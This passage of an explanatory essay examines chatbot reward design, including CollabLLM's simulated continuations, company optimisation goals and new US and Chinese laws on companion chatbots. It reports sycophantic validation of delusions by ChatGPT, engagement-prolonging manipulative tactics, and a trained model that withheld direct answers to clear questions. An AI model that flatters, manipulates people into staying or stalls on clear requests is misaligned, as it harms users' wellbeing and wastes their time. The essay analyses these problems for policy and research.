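A later rating also helps only if the harm happens before the user gives it. When Williams and colleagues' simulated users rated the chatbot, they had already taken a risk but had so far only enjoyed it. Users never notice some harms, as with the Claude users who adopted false beliefs and went on approving.

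### Rewards from simulated continuations

Another approach is to judge a reply by how the rest of the conversation would probably go. Chai's continuation label also depends on what happens after the reply, but it records only whether the user stays. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) assessed whether the user ends up with what they came for.

For each candidate reply $m$ to the conversation so far, $t$, they had GPT-4o mini play the user for the next few turns, $f$, and averaged the score of the resulting conversations:

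$$\text{reward}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\,[R(t, m, f)]$$

$$R = \text{task success} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + \text{interactivity}$$

Task success measures how well the result matches a known goal, such as the right answer to a maths problem. The middle term is a penalty for the total amount the user has to read and write. Interactivity is a score from 0 to 1 that a language model gives for how engaging the conversation was.

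Simulating later turns changes which replies score well. In one example, a user wanted a program to split a text file into words but gave few details. One candidate reply supplied finished code that also converted everything to lower case and deleted common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other asked which settings the user preferred. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code because it looked more complete. The question scored better in the simulated continuations because the user's answer led to a working program. Simulating two turns ahead gave the best balance between benefit and computation.

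The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared it with the same model under instructions to ask clarifying questions:

| Simulated conversations | Told to ask questions | Trained on continuations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maths problems solved | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Coding problems solved | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Overlap with the target document (BLEU score) | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Tokens per maths conversation | 2,900 | 2,370 |
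| Interactivity when editing documents (0–100) | 62 | 92 |

Wu and colleagues report that task performance improved by 18.5% on average, but this is a relative figure. In maths, the number of problems solved rose from 25 to 33 out of 200, a difference that could be due to chance. The large gain in interactivity is unsurprising because the training reward included it.

In a more convincing study, 201 people wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with one of the chatbots. Those who used the trained version were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original Llama and took 10.4% less time. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". The results are useful evidence that a chatbot can please people without prolonging their work. But everyone had to send at least eight messages, so the study can't show whether people would have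 finished in fewer.

The trained model also asked too many questions. In a test with both ambiguous and clear questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but failed to answer 28% of the clear ones directly, up from 10%. Some participants had to repeat information they had already given.

The length penalty is capped at 1, so it stops increasing once a conversation is long enough. If $\lambda$ is 0.0005, it reaches the cap at 2,000 tokens, and a conversation of 20,000 tokens gets the same penalty. Beyond 2,000 tokens, only the interactivity score and task success can change the reward. The problem would be worse in a companion app, because a lonely person's conversation has no correct answer against which to score task success, which leaves a reward based mostly on engagement.

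### What companies say they optimise for

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes a goal much like that of *CollabLLM*. The company writes that it cares more about whether people do what they came to do than about time spent or clicks. It says it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

Return visits are a weak test of that goal. The sycophantic update of April 2025 brought people back more often in its A/B test, according to employees who spoke to the *New York Times*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises the newspaper's investigation as showing that OpenAI had tuned the chatbot to increase interaction. The newspaper found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalised and three died.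 These cases can't show what the training objective contributed. Some of the events also predate OpenAI's August 2025 statement, but the company set its internal goal of raising daily use two months after it.

The best evidence that behaviour changed is that GPT-5, which OpenAI released the same month, was less validating than GPT-4o. But by then OpenAI had also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, so the stated objective may have had little to do with the change.

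In the January 2026 version of its constitution, a public document about how Claude should behave, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. This standard clearly rules out compulsive use as a goal, but it is hard to measure. An Anthropic reward model built with related aims had little effect on harmful replies in tests by Sharma, McCain and colleagues.

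AI companion companies have set different goals, such as entertainment at Chai and engagement for Meta's AI characters. The wellness app Flourish never tried to keep users from leaving, but its stated purpose may not be the reason.

A company that wanted to optimise for well-being could measure it directly, but the measurement would be slow. A trial like that of Kirk and colleagues, with about 2,000 people over four weeks, could help the company decide whether to release a major new version, but it can't supply a reward for each reply.

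### Whether replacing users' ratings is paternalistic

A developer who stops training on users' ratings may seem to be claiming to know better than the users. Some adults enjoy compliments from a companion app while knowing that the compliments mean little. They could reasonably resent a contractor in another country, or a committee in San Francisco, deciding that their chatbot should be less warm. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some people who had not been asked about the change felt they had lost a friend.

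The usual reply is that people's considered judgments differ from their reactions in the moment and deserve more weight. The shopping study supports this. The people who gave the misleading chatbot 3.74 stars lowered their own rating to 2.65 once they knew what they had bought. The hindsight method uses an estimate of this later rating as the reward, so the reward still relies on users' own values and corrects only for their mistaken beliefs.

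This reply is weaker when no fact is hidden from the user. A man who likes hearing that his poems are wonderful may know that the chatbot praises everyone's poems and still like the praise a month later. His considered judgment then matches his thumbs-up, and a developer who overrides it needs another reason, such as harm to him or other people.

Later judgments can be mistaken too. If Tom resigns with only a verbal offer and the contract arrives the next morning, he will probably remember the chatbot's advice as excellent. Over thousands of users, this kind of luck should average out, as long as users who lost their jobs answer the survey as often as those who didn't.

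Training on approval also imposes the developer's objective on users, rather than simply deferring to them. Heart reactions to Meta's chatbot were rare, but training on them made it more cheerful with everyone, including people who had never pressed a heart and would have preferred a plain answer. The developer can let people choose in advance how the chatbot should respond to them. A gambler who is trying to stop, for example, could tell it not to encourage him if he later wants to gamble. Following that instruction respects his wishes better than rewarding whatever he approves of in the moment, and it doesn't change how the chatbot treats other users.

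That solution assumes the user is an adult who can weigh the choice. The case for overriding immediate approval is stronger for children, and the newest American laws apply mainly to them.

### Rules on prolonged use and manipulative design

California's first companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies to remind users they know to be under 18, by default at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

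An earlier version of the bill went further, requiring reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to the text on CalMatters. At that stage, the bill also required notices every three hours for all users, according to a California State Assembly summary. Before the bill passed, legislators removed the engagement clause, which would have covered much of what a continuation label rewards.

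On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a stricter law, SB 1119. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties begin on 1 July, according to Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), deletes the three-hourly reminder for minors and gives no later date for that deletion, so the old reminder seems to lapse six months before the new rules begin. From July, a chatbot that accepts users under 18 must by default:

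- limit a child to one hour in a single session and two hours a day
- turn off push notifications

Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also provide usage reminders and, during long conversations, repeat that the chatbot is an AI. They must take reasonable measures to stop it from discouraging breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return often, or giving praise "disproportionate to the context". The same duty covers claims of a special relationship with the child and requests for purchases to keep the relationship going. A company that doesn't determine its users' ages must apply these protections to everyone.

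New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law on 28 October that also takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). For users under 18, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) prohibits flattery and sycophancy, emotional appeals, and replies that suggest the chatbot has human feelings or a personal relationship with the user, or that put engagement ahead of its safety guardrails. The state's 2025 companion law stays in force and requires that users, including adults, be told at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human.

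The ban on flattery has no exception for praise that fits the context. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, in which a chatbot tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that". The chatbot might be offering encouragement or breaking the law. The group also says it is unclear whether one unexpected reply is enough for a violation. Tech:NYC, an industry association, warns that companies may restrict tutoring and homework tools.

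These concerns are reasonable. In Naveed and Fain's tests, a chatbot with no special instructions nearly always gave warmer feedback when the user liked the work. Such a chatbot could break a strict reading of New York's rule many times a day. California's wording is easier to comply with, but also easier to satisfy formally without changing the chatbot's behavior.

Both laws cover appeals to guilt and affection more clearly than appeals to curiosity. They clearly cover a chatbot that tells a departing child it needs them, but may not cover one that says it has one more thing to tell the child. That tactic kept adults talking longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. California's rule against discouraging breaks might apply to it if a court reads the rule broadly. Neither law prohibits a company from training on continued conversation, as long as the chatbot's replies and hours stay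 within the limits.

China's Interim Measures, which also apply to adults, took effect on 15 July 2026 (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). According to the legal forum Just Security, they cover services for the Chinese public that imitate a person's character and keep up an emotional relationship. The December 2025 draft targeted addiction and other psychological harms (Singer and Sheehan, *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, 2026). It called for notices at login and every two hours that the user was talking to an AI, according to Techdatorom.

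The draft also told companies not to make users' dependence a design goal. Such a rule applies to the training objective itself, unlike the two American laws. To enforce it, a regulator would need to know which signals the company trained on and what the chatbot learned from them.
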